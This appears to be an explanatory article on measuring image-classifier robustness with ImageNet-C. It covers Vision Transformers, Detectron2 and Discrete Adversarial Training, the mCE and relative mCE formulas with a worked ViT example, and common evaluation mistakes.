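# Vision Transformers, Detectron2 and Discrete Adversarial Training as baselines for robustness to ImageNet-C corruptions

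## What Vision Transformers, Detectron2 and DAT are

ImageNet-C measures how well image classifiers handle corrupted photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They started with the validation images of ImageNet, the standard dataset for image recognition, and used algorithms to apply 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression artefacts, each at five levels of severity. A model must classify the corrupted images without having trained on these corruptions.

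Vision Transformers (ViTs), Detectron2 and Discrete Adversarial Training (DAT) are three well-known candidates for baselines on ImageNet-C. A ViT is a network architecture, Detectron2 is a software library and DAT is a way of training a network, so the three can't be ranked by robustness, although several related questions can be answered.

### Classification and detection

An image classifier takes a whole image and returns one label from a fixed list. In the standard ImageNet task, the list has 1,000 classes and the training set has about 1.3 million labelled images. The network computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. Even a photograph of a dog beside a bicycle gets a single label, which the benchmark counts as right or wrong.

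An object detector identifies and locates the objects in an image. It returns a list of rectangles, each with a class label and a confidence score. *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which introduced DAT, divides detection into classification and localization. A detector can fail at either, by mislabeling a box or placing it badly, and the usual score, average precision (AP), depends on both. Most work on detection uses COCO, a dataset with about 118,000 training images and 5,000 validation images. Some detectors also mark the exact pixels of each object, a task called instance segmentation.

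The classifiers and detectors here are discriminative models, which map an image directly to a label or a set of boxes without modelling how images arise. A discriminative classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of label $y$ given image $x$. A generative classifier instead learns $p(x \mid y)$, a model of what images of each class look like, and picks the label under which the given image is most likely.

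Whether a model is discriminative or generative depends on what it was trained to do, not on its architecture. *Your ViT is Secretly a Hybrid Discriminative-Generative Diffusion Model* (2022) describes one ViT trained both to classify images and to generate them, tested on small-image datasets such as CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the ViT, cites an earlier case, image GPT. This transformer first learned to model pixels generatively and was then used as a classifier, with at most 72% accuracy on ImageNet. DAT uses a generative image model to prepare the training images, but Mao and colleagues remove that model once training ends, and the remaining network is an ordinary discriminative one.

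### Distribution shift, with fog as the example

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is tested on. For example, a classifier trained on ImageNet might be tested on a photograph of a bus in fog. A person would still correctly label it a bus, but the fog lowers the contrast and fades the edges, so the image looks unlike most of the training images.

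Hendrycks and Dietterich give the idea a precise form. Let $f$ be the classifier and $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution that supplied its training images. Ordinary accuracy is the probability of a correct label on a fresh image from the same distribution:

$$\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x)=y\big)$$

Now let $C$ be a set of corruptions, of which fog is one, and let $c(x)$ be the image after corruption $c$. Corruption robustness is the same probability on corrupted images, averaged over the corruptions:

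$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\Big]$$

ImageNet-C measures average performance under corruptions such as fog, which are not tailored to any particular model. Research on adversarial robustness concerns the worst case, in which an attacker computes the small pixel change that most harms a particular model. The word "adversarial" in DAT's name refers to how the training images are generated, and a good ImageNet-C score for a DAT model is evidence of average-case robustness.

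Mao and colleagues tested a ViT-B/16, the base-sized ViT, trained with AugReg, a strong recipe of image augmentation and regularization. It correctly labelled 79.9% of clean ImageNet validation images but only 61.6% of the same images with fog added, a drop of about 18 percentage points.

Hendrycks and Dietterich generate the synthetic fog in this test with the diamond-square algorithm, which produces cloud-like textures, and use a different pattern for each image. The photographs and labels stay the same, so the test isolates the effect of fog. Real foggy photographs would probably differ from ImageNet in other ways, such as the time of day or the kind of place.

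Corruption is one of several kinds of distribution shift. *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021) uses "distribution shift" to mean exactly these image corruptions, while *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) uses ImageNet-C alongside ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, which test other kinds of shift. ImageNet-R contains cartoons, graphics and other artistic renditions of the ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

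A shift also exists only relative to a training set. If a model is trained on fogged images, fog is no longer a shift for that model. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discourage training on the ImageNet-C corruptions and ask researchers who do it anyway to say so clearly.

### What each name refers to

| Name | Kind of thing | Task | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer (ViT) | Network architecture | Image classification; also serves as a component of detectors | One score per class |
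| Detectron2 | Software library from Meta | Object detection and segmentation | Depends on the model chosen: boxes with labels, masks, body poses |
| DAT (Discrete Adversarial Training) | Training method | Training classifiers or detectors | New weights for a network whose layers stay the same |

A Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and relates the patches to one another by self-attention. Dosovitskiy and colleagues defined three sizes: Base (86 million parameters), Large (307 million) and Huge (632 million). The usual notation adds the patch size, so ViT-L/16 is the Large model with patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

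An architecture specifies a network's layers, but the numbers inside them come from training. The same ViT-L/16 reached 85.30% on ImageNet after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a public set of 14 million images, and 87.76% after pretraining on JFT-300M, an in-house Google set of 303 million. Later designs also vary widely. *A survey of the Vision Transformers and their CNN-Transformer based Variants* (Khan, Rauf and colleagues, 2023) sorts them into six categories, with seven more for hybrids that combine self-attention with convolution, the older method of processing images through small local filters. A comparison against "a ViT" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the model's size, training data and training recipe.

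The name Detectron2 is even less specific about which model to test, because it refers to a library of detection algorithms. Facebook AI (now part of Meta) announced the library in October 2019 in a post titled *Detectron2*, which describes it as a complete rewrite of an earlier platform called Detectron. It runs on PyTorch, a widely used framework for building neural networks. Meta AI's *Detectron2* page lists Mask R-CNN, RetinaNet, Faster R-CNN and several other algorithms. Users can replace almost any part of a detector with their own.

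Detectron2 is designed for that flexibility, so "Detectron2's accuracy" means nothing unless the model is specified. For example, *Exploring Plain Vision Transformer Backbones for Object Detection* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2022) introduces ViTDet, a detector whose code Meta distributes with Detectron2, and tests several versions on COCO. Three of these versions could each be called "the Detectron2 baseline", but their scores differ. With Mask R-CNN as the detection part and a ViT-B supplying the image features, the detector scored 47.8 AP. Adding a feature pyramid, which gives the detector the same features at several resolutions so that it can find large and small objects, raised this to 51.2. Also replacing the ViT-B with a ViT-L raised it to 54.6.

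DAT is a training method, though writers sometimes list it next to ViT as if it were an architecture. It changes each training image slightly to raise the network's loss, rebuilds the result from a finite set of learned visual codes, and trains the network on the rebuilt image. Mao and colleagues state that DAT "needs not to modify the model architecture", and they apply it both to ViTs and to ResNet50, a standard convolutional network. After training, the network takes in ordinary images and runs the same layers as before.

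### Which DAT a paper means

The mistake is understandable because another DAT is an architecture. *Vision Transformer with Deformable Attention* (Xia, Pan and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Deformable Attention Transformer, also shortened to DAT, a ViT variant that learns which positions in an image its attention should sample. It came out in the same year as Discrete Adversarial Training. *A Memory-Efficient Framework for Deformable Transformer with Neural Architecture Search* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) still uses "DAT" to mean the deformable network when discussing how to fit it onto hardware.

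In this setting, DAT always means Discrete Adversarial Training. Elsewhere, the citation is the safest guide to which DAT is meant, but the year is needed to tell two of the papers apart. Xiaofeng Mao is the first author of the Discrete Adversarial Training paper and Wendong Mao of the hardware paper, so both can be cited as "DAT (Mao et al.)".

Readers can also tell which DAT a text means by checking whether it treats DAT as a training method or as a backbone, the part of a vision system that extracts features from the image. The deformable network is a backbone and comes in sizes (DAT-T, DAT-S and DAT-B) with their own parameter counts, such as 88 million for DAT-B. Discrete Adversarial Training is a training method, so it has no sizes or parameter counts, and it usually appears in results tables after a model's name, as in "ViT + DAT". Words such as "codebook" and "visual words" suggest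 the training method, while "offsets" or "deformed points" suggest the network.

Other training methods share the abbreviation DAT. In *DAT*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) propose Dual Adversarial Training, which also aims to make image classifiers robust but works by altering the frequency content of training images. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) uses the abbreviation for a method that protects language models against attacks.

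Two methods from 2022 are called DAT, and confusing them would spoil a comparison in a way that is hard to notice. Xia and colleagues report 84.0% clean ImageNet accuracy for DAT-B, while Mao, Chen and colleagues report 81.46% for a ViT-B/16 trained with Discrete Adversarial Training. A table could list either figure as "DAT, base size, 2022". Both papers also report results on COCO, so the presence of detection results doesn't distinguish them.

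### What can fairly stand beside what

A baseline is the model before the change under study, and it shows how much of a result the change accounts for. The choice of baseline can alter the conclusion. On ImageNet-C, the headline score is the mean corruption error (mCE), for which lower is better. Mao and colleagues report an mCE of 44.65 for a ViT-B/16 trained with DAT and the AugReg recipe. A ViT with AugReg alone scores 54.50, so DAT accounts for an improvement of about 10 points. Comparing the DAT model with a plain ViT, which scores 77.61, would give an improvement of 33 points, but 23 of those are the difference between the two baselines. Mao and colleagues kept each base model's original training settings so that readers could subtract the matching baseline.

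(AlexNet, an older network, also goes by the name of baseline in this field. Its job is different: the ImageNet-C score divides every model's errors by AlexNet's, to allow for some corruptions being harder than others.)

The three names refer to different kinds of thing, so combining them is more natural than choosing between them. A ViT can be trained with DAT, and a detector can use a ViT as its backbone, as ViTDet does. Mao and colleagues also trained detectors with DAT, using EfficientDet and YOLOv3, neither of which is among the detector families Meta lists for Detectron2. Training a Detectron2 detector that has a ViT backbone with DAT would be a natural next step, but their results do not cover it. Image size is a practical obstacle, because the computation needed to rebuild images grows so fast with resolution that Mao and colleagues kept to inputs smaller than 512 pixels, whereas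 ViTDet takes images of 1,024 by 1,024.

Only classifiers can take the ImageNet-C test directly, because its score counts wrong labels, with one label per image from a list of 1,000 classes, and a detector outputs boxes. Adding a classification layer to a detector's backbone would make it possible to score the backbone, but not the parts of the detector that locate objects. Detectors have their own corrupted test sets, and *VITA* (2022) names three: PASCAL-C, COCO-C and Cityscapes-C. An mCE from ImageNet-C and an AP from COCO-C measure different things in different units, so one cannot be converted into the other.

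The first step is to run ImageNet-C and make sure the score is correct, because every later comparison depends on it. The second is to choose a baseline ViT whose size, training data and recipe are documented. The third is to find out which corruptions it handles poorly, since a single average can hide the fact that a model copes with noise but fails in fog. The fourth is to choose a way to improve the baseline, with DAT as one candidate, and train the improved model from the same starting point. Any detector needs a separate test on corrupted detection images. The last step is to judge the result, including whether it would hold in real fog as well as simulated fog.

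## Running ImageNet-C and computing its score

ImageNet-C contains 75 altered copies of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, one for each of Hendrycks and Dietterich's 15 corruptions at each of five severities. That makes 3.75 million test images, almost three times the size of the ImageNet training set.

The benchmark tests each corruption at five severities because the same corruption can be harmless or destructive. Impulse noise at severity 1 leaves a frog in a photograph easy to recognise, but at severity 5 it almost hides the frog. The score combines all five severities, so a model can't score well by handling only mild corruption.

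### The 15 corruptions

Three of the corruptions are kinds of noise. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to every pixel, as happens in poor light. Shot noise imitates the grain caused by light reaching a sensor as separate particles. Impulse noise scatters wrongly coloured pixels over the image, as bit errors can.

Four of the corruptions are kinds of blur. Defocus blur imitates an out-of-focus lens, and glass blur imitates a view through a frosted window. Motion blur occurs when the camera moves quickly, and zoom blur occurs when it moves quickly towards the object.

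The weather group contains snow, frost, fog and brightness. Snow covers parts of the scene with falling flakes, and frost imitates ice crystals on a lens or window. Brightness is included because it represents changes in daylight.

The last four corruptions are digital. Contrast changes the difference between light and dark areas. Elastic transformation stretches or squeezes small regions of the image. Pixelation produces the blockiness seen when a low-resolution image is enlarged, and JPEG compression adds the artefacts of that file format.

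Hendrycks and Dietterich also published four extra corruptions, one for each group, for use during development. Speckle noise tends to be stronger where the pixel is brighter. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Spatter imitates rain or mud on the lens, and saturate makes the colours stronger or weaker. Most methods for improving robustness have settings to choose, such as how strongly to alter the training images. A researcher who chose them by their effect on the 15 test corruptions would overestimate the model's robustness to new corruptions, so researchers can tune on the extra four instead.

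### What the model may train on

The protocol lets researchers train on ImageNet and any other training set. They may crop and mirror the training images as usual, and add distortions that are not in the test, such as uniform noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich advise against training on the test corruptions because such training generalized poorly in earlier experiments. For example, networks trained on one type of blur did not learn to handle other types. A model fitted to the 15 test corruptions could therefore have an excellent score but fail on other corruptions.

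This rule is easy to break unknowingly because standard augmentation recipes contain operations that resemble the test corruptions. In *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, Fischer and Alemi (2020) trained models with AutoAugment, a learned collection of image edits, and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, a small-image version of the benchmark. They later learned that AutoAugment's default edits for CIFAR-10 include changes of brightness and contrast, which are two of the test corruptions. As the protocol requires, they disclosed this and warned against comparing those scores with other papers' results. AugReg, the recipe behind the baseline ViT in the worked example below, uses a similar collection called RandAugment, so its edits also need to be checked against the test corruptions.

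Training with noise raises the problem more directly. In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019), Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues added squares of Gaussian noise to training images. They chose the size of the squares and the strength of the noise by testing models on images with Gaussian noise, and they argue that this avoids overfitting to the benchmark. The argument is weak for the noise group, since Gaussian noise is one of the 15 corruptions and shot noise is closely related to it. But their method also improves on the baseline in a second score that leaves out all three noise corruptions. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) also includes models trained on Gaussian noise, and it omits that corruption from its overall score.

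### From error rates to mCE

The score starts from the top-1 error rate, the share of images for which the model's first choice of label is wrong. Let $E_{s,c}^f$ be the error rate of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error (CE) adds up the model's five error rates and divides the total by AlexNet's total for the same corruption:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

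The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, usually multiplied by 100:

$$\mathrm{mCE}^f=100\times\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c^f$$

AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, has an mCE of 100 by definition. A model with an mCE of 50 makes about half as many errors as AlexNet, averaged over the corruptions. The mCE can exceed 100 because it is measured relative to AlexNet's errors. SqueezeNet, a small network designed to use few parameters, scores 104.4 even though it makes slightly fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images.

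ImageNet-C scoring divides a model's error on each corruption by AlexNet's because the corruptions differ widely in difficulty. AlexNet mislabels 92.3% of images with impulse noise but only 56.5% of images with altered brightness. In a plain average, a model's errors on the hardest corruptions would make up most of the total. After the division, a score of 100 on any corruption means the model did as badly as AlexNet.

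Using AlexNet as the baseline is a convention, and Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline would do. However, the choice gives more weight to improvements on the corruptions where AlexNet's error was lowest. Cutting a model's error by one percentage point lowers its CE by 1.8 points for brightness (100 divided by 56.5) but by only 1.1 points for impulse noise (100 divided by 92.3).

The division also has to come after the sum over severities, because dividing at each severity and then averaging the five ratios gives a different number.

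### A worked example

The ViT-B/16 trained with AugReg is a good example because Mao and colleagues publish both its accuracy on each corruption and its final mCE. The AlexNet errors come from Hendrycks and Dietterich, and *VITA* lists the same 15 values. Both the accuracies and the AlexNet errors are averages over the five severities, so dividing the model's average error by AlexNet's gives the same result as dividing the sums.

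With fog, for example, the ViT labels 61.6% of images correctly, so its error is 38.4%. Dividing that by AlexNet's error of 81.9% gives 0.469, or a CE of 46.9.

| Corruption | ViT accuracy (%) | ViT error (%) | AlexNet error (%) | CE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gaussian noise | 61.9 | 38.1 | 88.6 | 43.0 |
| Shot noise | 58.3 | 41.7 | 89.4 | 46.6 |
| Impulse noise | 58.4 | 41.6 | 92.3 | 45.1 |
| Defocus blur | 47.9 | 52.1 | 82.0 | 63.5 |
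| Glass blur | 43.0 | 57.0 | 82.6 | 69.0 |
| Motion blur | 54.2 | 45.8 | 78.6 | 58.3 |
| Zoom blur | 41.6 | 58.4 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| Snow | 52.1 | 47.9 | 86.7 | 55.2 |
| Frost | 59.5 | 40.5 | 82.7 | 49.0 |
| Fog | 61.6 | 38.4 | 81.9 | 46.9 |
| Brightness | 74.8 | 25.2 | 56.5 | 44.6 |
| Contrast | 60.2 | 39.8 | 85.3 | 46.7 |
| Elastic transformation | 58.0 | 42.0 | 64.6 | 65.0 |
| Pixelation | 65.9 | 34.1 | 71.8 | 47.5 |
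| JPEG compression | 61.4 | 38.6 | 60.7 | 63.6 |
| **Average** | **57.3** | **42.7** | **78.9** | **54.5** |

The 15 corruption errors add up to 817.2, and dividing by 15 gives an mCE of 54.5. Mao and colleagues report 54.50, so their score follows the standard formula with the standard AlexNet errors.

The plain average error, which is how often the model is wrong on a corrupted image, is 42.7%. Calculating it from the printed average accuracy of 57.2% gives 42.8% because of rounding. The mCE describes the same model on the same images, but measures its error relative to AlexNet's.

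Dividing 42.7 by 78.9 in the bottom row of the table gives 54.1%, which doesn't match the last column. The difference is small for this model, but it shows why the division has to be done separately for each corruption.

Dividing by AlexNet's error also changes which corruptions look difficult. The ViT's error rates on JPEG compression and Gaussian noise are almost equal, at 38.6% and 38.1%, but its corruption errors (CEs) are 63.6 and 43.0 because AlexNet's error rate is much higher on noise than on compression. A high CE can mean that the model is weak on a corruption or that AlexNet was relatively strong on it, so identifying a model's weaknesses requires both its error rates and its CEs.

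### Relative mCE and the 2019 result

A model can lower its mCE by becoming more accurate on all images. If a new classifier's error rate is ten percentage points lower than an old one's on clean images and on every corruption, its mCE will also be lower, even though corruptions raise both classifiers' error rates by the same amount.

Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a second measure, the relative mCE, which counts only the errors that the corruption adds. It subtracts each model's clean error before dividing:

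$$\text{Relative CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^f-E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

The relative mCE is again the average over the 15 corruptions, times 100. The formula as originally printed lacks the inner brackets, so it could be read as subtracting the clean error once instead of five times. For ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise, subtracting it at every severity gives 104, which matches the published value, while subtracting it once gives about 83.

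The two measures led to different conclusions about progress up to 2019. The mCE fell from 100 for AlexNet to 76.7 for ResNet-50, so newer networks made fewer mistakes on corrupted images. The relative mCE rose from 100 to 105.0, which means ResNet-50 lost slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet. Its mCE was lower almost entirely because it was better at recognising images in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet.

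| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |
| ViT-B/16 with AugReg | 20.1 | 54.5 | 66.6 |

Their conclusion doesn't hold for every network they tested. DenseNet-121 and the two ResNeXts, convolutional networks that combine features from more layers or parallel paths, have relative scores well below 100. DenseNet-121 is the clearest case. It makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but has better scores on both measures, so its advantage under corruption can't come from better recognition in general.

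Applying the formula to the accuracies in the worked example and the ViT's clean accuracy of 79.91% gives the ViT's value of 66.6. By this measure, the ViT loses about a third less accuracy to corruption than AlexNet does. The ViT had a much stronger training recipe than the other networks in the table, so its row isn't evidence that the architecture alone makes the difference.

Relative mCE can make a bad model look robust, because a bad model has little accuracy to lose. A classifier that gave every image the same label would be wrong 99.9% of the time with or without corruption, so its relative mCE would be zero, a perfect score, while its mCE would be about 129. Relative mCE is useful only alongside the clean error and the ordinary mCE.

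It is also sensitive to a few corruptions that had little effect on AlexNet. JPEG compression raised AlexNet's error by only 17.2 percentage points. Because the formula divides by this small increase, SqueezeNet's relative CE for JPEG reaches 229.

### Mistakes that make scores incomparable

Papers sometimes report the average error as mCE. The two are easy to confuse because both are averages over corruptions, usually given as percentages, and lower is better. The mistake always makes the model look better than it is. The AugReg ViT has an average error of 42.7%, while the same ViT trained with DAT has an mCE of 44.65. A table that mixed the two measures would rank the baseline above the DAT model, even though DAT lowers the average error to 34.8%.

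One way to detect this is to add the reported score to the model's average accuracy on the corrupted images. If the sum is 100, the score is an average error. When a paper gives no average accuracy, published models can serve as a rough guide. The mCE is between 1.26 and 1.28 times the average error for AlexNet, ResNet-50 and the ViT with and without DAT. Fischer and Alemi avoid the problem because they define and report both measures.

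A related mistake is to use a different divisor. Gontijo Lopes and colleagues report two scores for each ImageNet model. "Original mCE" divides by AlexNet's errors, and their standard ResNet-50 scores 0.753, or 75.3 on the usual scale. "mCE" divides by the errors of that same ResNet-50, which therefore scores 1.00. They explain the difference, but a reader who copied the wrong column would conclude that their ResNet-50 was no better than AlexNet. A score of exactly 1 or 100 for any network other than AlexNet shows that its errors were used as the divisor.

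#### Counting 19 corruptions instead of 15

The four extra corruptions can be included in the average by mistake because software often handles all 19 together. For example, the loader in TorchUncertainty, a code library for measuring how uncertain a model is, lists an "extra" archive for download alongside the noise, blur, weather and digital archives (*Source code for torch_uncertainty.datasets.classification.imagenet.imagenet_c*). A script that looped over everything in the download would average 19 corruptions. TensorFlow also offers the 15 standard corruptions and the extra four in one dataset, although its description counts them separately.

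The mistake also appears in papers. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representations of images, describes ImageNet-C as having 19 corruptions. It tests only Gaussian and shot noise, and it omits severity 5 because corruption at that level often hides the object. These choices may suit its purpose, but the results can't be converted into an mCE. The published AlexNet errors are averages over all five severities, so they are the wrong divisor for a test that covers four.

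Checking that AlexNet scores 100 will not reveal whether a test includes the four extra corruptions. If the script divides by the right error, AlexNet scores 100 on every corruption, so its average is 100 with or without them. Counting the combinations of corruption and severity is a better check, since the standard test has 75 and a test with 19 corruptions has 95. The extra four are intended for tuning. Including them in the test can raise or lower a score, depending on the model, but will tend to help a model that researchers tuned on them.

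#### Generating the corruptions again

The code for the corruptions is public, so a test script can corrupt the images in memory as it runs, without the download. This test differs from ImageNet-C because Hendrycks and Dietterich saved their images as lightly compressed JPEG files, which added a little JPEG damage to every image on top of its named corruption.

The effect can be very large. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* reports a test of an InceptionV3 convolutional network trained on images with Gaussian noise. On Gaussian noise at severity 5, the network labelled 57% of images correctly when the noise was added in memory, but only 10% when the images were loaded from the published files. It classified one image of a space shuttle correctly with 99% confidence when the image was uncompressed, but labelled the compressed version a submarine, although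 people can hardly see the difference between the two.

That is an extreme case, since it involves a single corruption at the strongest severity and a model trained on noise. Results from Gontijo Lopes and colleagues show the effect on an overall score. They tested the same models on the published files and on a version of 12 corruptions without the extra compression. Their training method cut ResNet-50's score by 5% on the published files (from 0.753 to 0.714) and by 13% without the compression (from 1.00 to 0.872).

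Without the noise corruptions, the reductions nearly agree, at 3.5% on the published files and 3.1% on the uncompressed ones. So the choice of files matters most for noise, especially for methods that train on noise. A plausible explanation is that these models learn to ignore clean, pixel-by-pixel noise, but compression turns it into something they have not seen. Unusually good results on the three noise corruptions, alongside ordinary results on the other 12, are a reason to check which files a paper used.

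In the notes to their code, Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly recommend the JPEG files, because everyone then tests on identical images and the score doesn't change from run to run. The uncompressed version tests noise without compression, but hardly any published scores could be compared with the result. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) keeps both and treats them as separate tests, labelling the corruptions "in memory" or "on disk". That is the safest approach for anyone who needs the uncompressed images too.

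#### Resizing and cropping

The published ImageNet-C images are already 224 by 224 pixels, the input size of most ImageNet classifiers. Evaluation scripts usually resize a clean ImageNet photograph so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, then crop it to the central 224 by 224. Doing the same to an ImageNet-C image enlarges it and cuts away about 23% of its area. The enlargement also smooths the noise and stretches the blur, so the model is no longer tested on the intended corruption.

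This mistake produces no error message and doesn't affect clean accuracy, because the same steps are correct for the clean images. The order of the steps also matters. According to its release notes, version 3.1.0 of TensorFlow's regenerated dataset fixed the order of cropping and resizing, as well as the file encoding. Two papers that both used "the TensorFlow version" may therefore have tested on different images if one used the earlier release.

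Some ViTs take larger inputs, such as 384 by 384 pixels. Enlarging the published ImageNet-C images is the simplest solution, but it is a different test from corrupting the original photographs at the larger size, so a paper should state which it used. The number of crops can also differ, and averaging predictions over ten crops of each image would give a better score than using one. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried this with a ResNet-50 and found that it improved accuracy in general but did not noticeably improve robustness.

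### Checking the whole pipeline

Testing a model with a known score checks for all of these mistakes at once. The standard ResNet-50 is the obvious choice. Hendrycks and Dietterich report a clean error of 23.87% and an mCE of 76.7 for it, as do Mao and colleagues. A new pipeline should reproduce both numbers before anyone uses it to test a ViT. The ResNet-50 needs to be one with that clean error, because ResNet-50s trained with other recipes have different scores.

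If the mCE is wrong, the individual corruption errors help locate the fault. The published values for ResNet-50 are 80 for Gaussian noise, 82 for shot noise, 83 for impulse noise, 66 for fog and 57 for brightness. If only the noise values are too low, the script has probably generated the corruptions itself. If nearly all the values are off, the cause is more likely the resizing, the pixel scaling or the divisor.

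Even with a correct pipeline, one still needs to test one's own baseline. The leaderboard that Hendrycks and Dietterich maintain lists Patch Uniform, a training method by Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, at 74.3. According to a note below the leaderboard, the Gontijo Lopes team's own ResNet-50 scored 80.6 before they applied the method, so the improvement was 6.3 points. Comparing 74.3 with the standard ResNet-50's score would show an improvement of only 2.4 points.

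## Choosing a Vision Transformer baseline

Two ViTs can have mCEs as different as 78 and 34. Both process images the same way, so most of the difference comes from their size, pretraining and training recipe.

### How a ViT classifies an image

A ViT-B/16 cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch has 16 by 16 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it contains 768 numbers. The network multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix, the same one for every patch, to produce a vector called a token.

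Self-attention ignores the order of the tokens, so without position information the network would give an image the same label even if its patches were shuffled. The network therefore adds a learned position vector to each token, one for each place in the grid. It also adds a class token, which corresponds to no part of the image and brings the total to 197 tokens. The class token gathers information from the patches as it passes through the network, and a final layer turns its vector into 1,000 class scores.

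The tokens pass through 12 blocks in the Base model, 24 in the Large and 32 in the Huge. In each block, self-attention mixes information between tokens, then a small feed-forward network processes each token separately. Both add their output to the tokens instead of replacing them.

For self-attention, the network multiplies each token by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, give the standard formula, in which $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens and $d$ is the length of each query:

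$$\operatorname{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\operatorname{Softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

For example, an image might have three patches, with queries, keys and values of length 4. The first patch has the query (1, 1, 1, 1), and the three patches have the keys (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 1, −1). Multiplying the query by each key, entry by entry, and adding up gives 4, 2 and 0. Dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ gives 2, 1 and 0. The softmax raises $e$ to each of these powers and divides by the total, which gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the three values are (4, 0, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 4, 0), the output for the first patch is (2.66, 0.98, 0.36, 0).

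Now suppose that noise in the second patch changes its key to (1, 1, 1, 1). The weights become 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063, and the output for the first patch becomes (1.87, 1.87, 0.25, 0), although the first patch has not changed. Damage to one patch can therefore affect every other patch within a single ViT layer, whereas it spreads more slowly through a convolutional network because each layer combines only neighbouring positions. Attention could also help a ViT, since a damaged patch can draw on undamaged ones anywhere in the image, and only testing can show which effect is larger.

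In each block, the Base model runs 12 of these attention operations in parallel, each with its own matrices and vectors of length 64, and combines the results.

### Three ViTs and a ResNet

Mao and colleagues report results for three ViTs that could each serve as "the ViT baseline", along with the standard ResNet-50.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE |
|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 76.13 | 76.70 |
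| Plain ViT-B/16 | 72.00 | 77.61 |
| ViT-B/16 with AugReg | 79.91 | 54.50 |
| ViT-Huge with MAE pretraining | 86.90 | 33.92 |

Comparing the ResNet-50 with the plain ViT suggests that ViTs are slightly less robust than convolutional networks, while comparing it with the ViT-Huge suggests that ViTs make fewer than half as many errors. All four scores may be correct, but neither comparison isolates the effect of the architecture.

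Even "plain ViT-B/16" is ambiguous. The one in the table has a clean accuracy of 72.00%, while *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* reports 77.91% for a ViT-B/16 that was also trained only on ImageNet and whose name also lists no augmentation recipe.

### The effect of the training recipe

The plain ViT-B/16 and the AugReg ViT-B/16 have the same layers, so comparing them comes closest to isolating the effect of the training recipe. AugReg uses RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen edits to each training image, and MixUp, which blends two images and their labels. It also uses regularization, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its training set.

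ViTs need this help more than convolutional networks do. Convolution builds in useful assumptions, such as that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears, while a ViT has to learn most of this from examples. Paul and Chen cite a finding by Steiner and others, who developed AugReg, that ViTs particularly need strong regularization when the pretraining set is small.

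The recipe's 23-point reduction in mCE comes only partly from better recognition in general, which also lowers clean error from 28.0% to 20.1%. If the plain ViT's mCE is about 1.27 times its average error on corrupted images, as it is for similar models, the plain ViT mislabels about 61% of those images. On that estimate, corruption adds about 33 percentage points to its error rate, compared with 23 for the AugReg ViT.

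Augmentation and regularization may not account for the whole difference. Mao and colleagues do not list either model's pretraining data in their results table, so a difference in data could explain some of the gap. Any overlap between RandAugment's edits and the test corruptions could also contribute.

The MAE (masked autoencoding) recipe changes the pretraining task. It hides most of an image's patches and trains the network to reconstruct them from the rest, which requires no labels. Researchers then discard the part of the network that reconstructs patches and train the remainder to classify labelled images.

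The MAE model has an mCE 20.6 points lower than the AugReg ViT, but it is also a ViT-Huge, with more than seven times as many parameters. The table includes neither a ViT-Base pretrained with MAE nor a ViT-Huge trained with AugReg, so it can't show how much of the improvement is due to MAE and how much to size.

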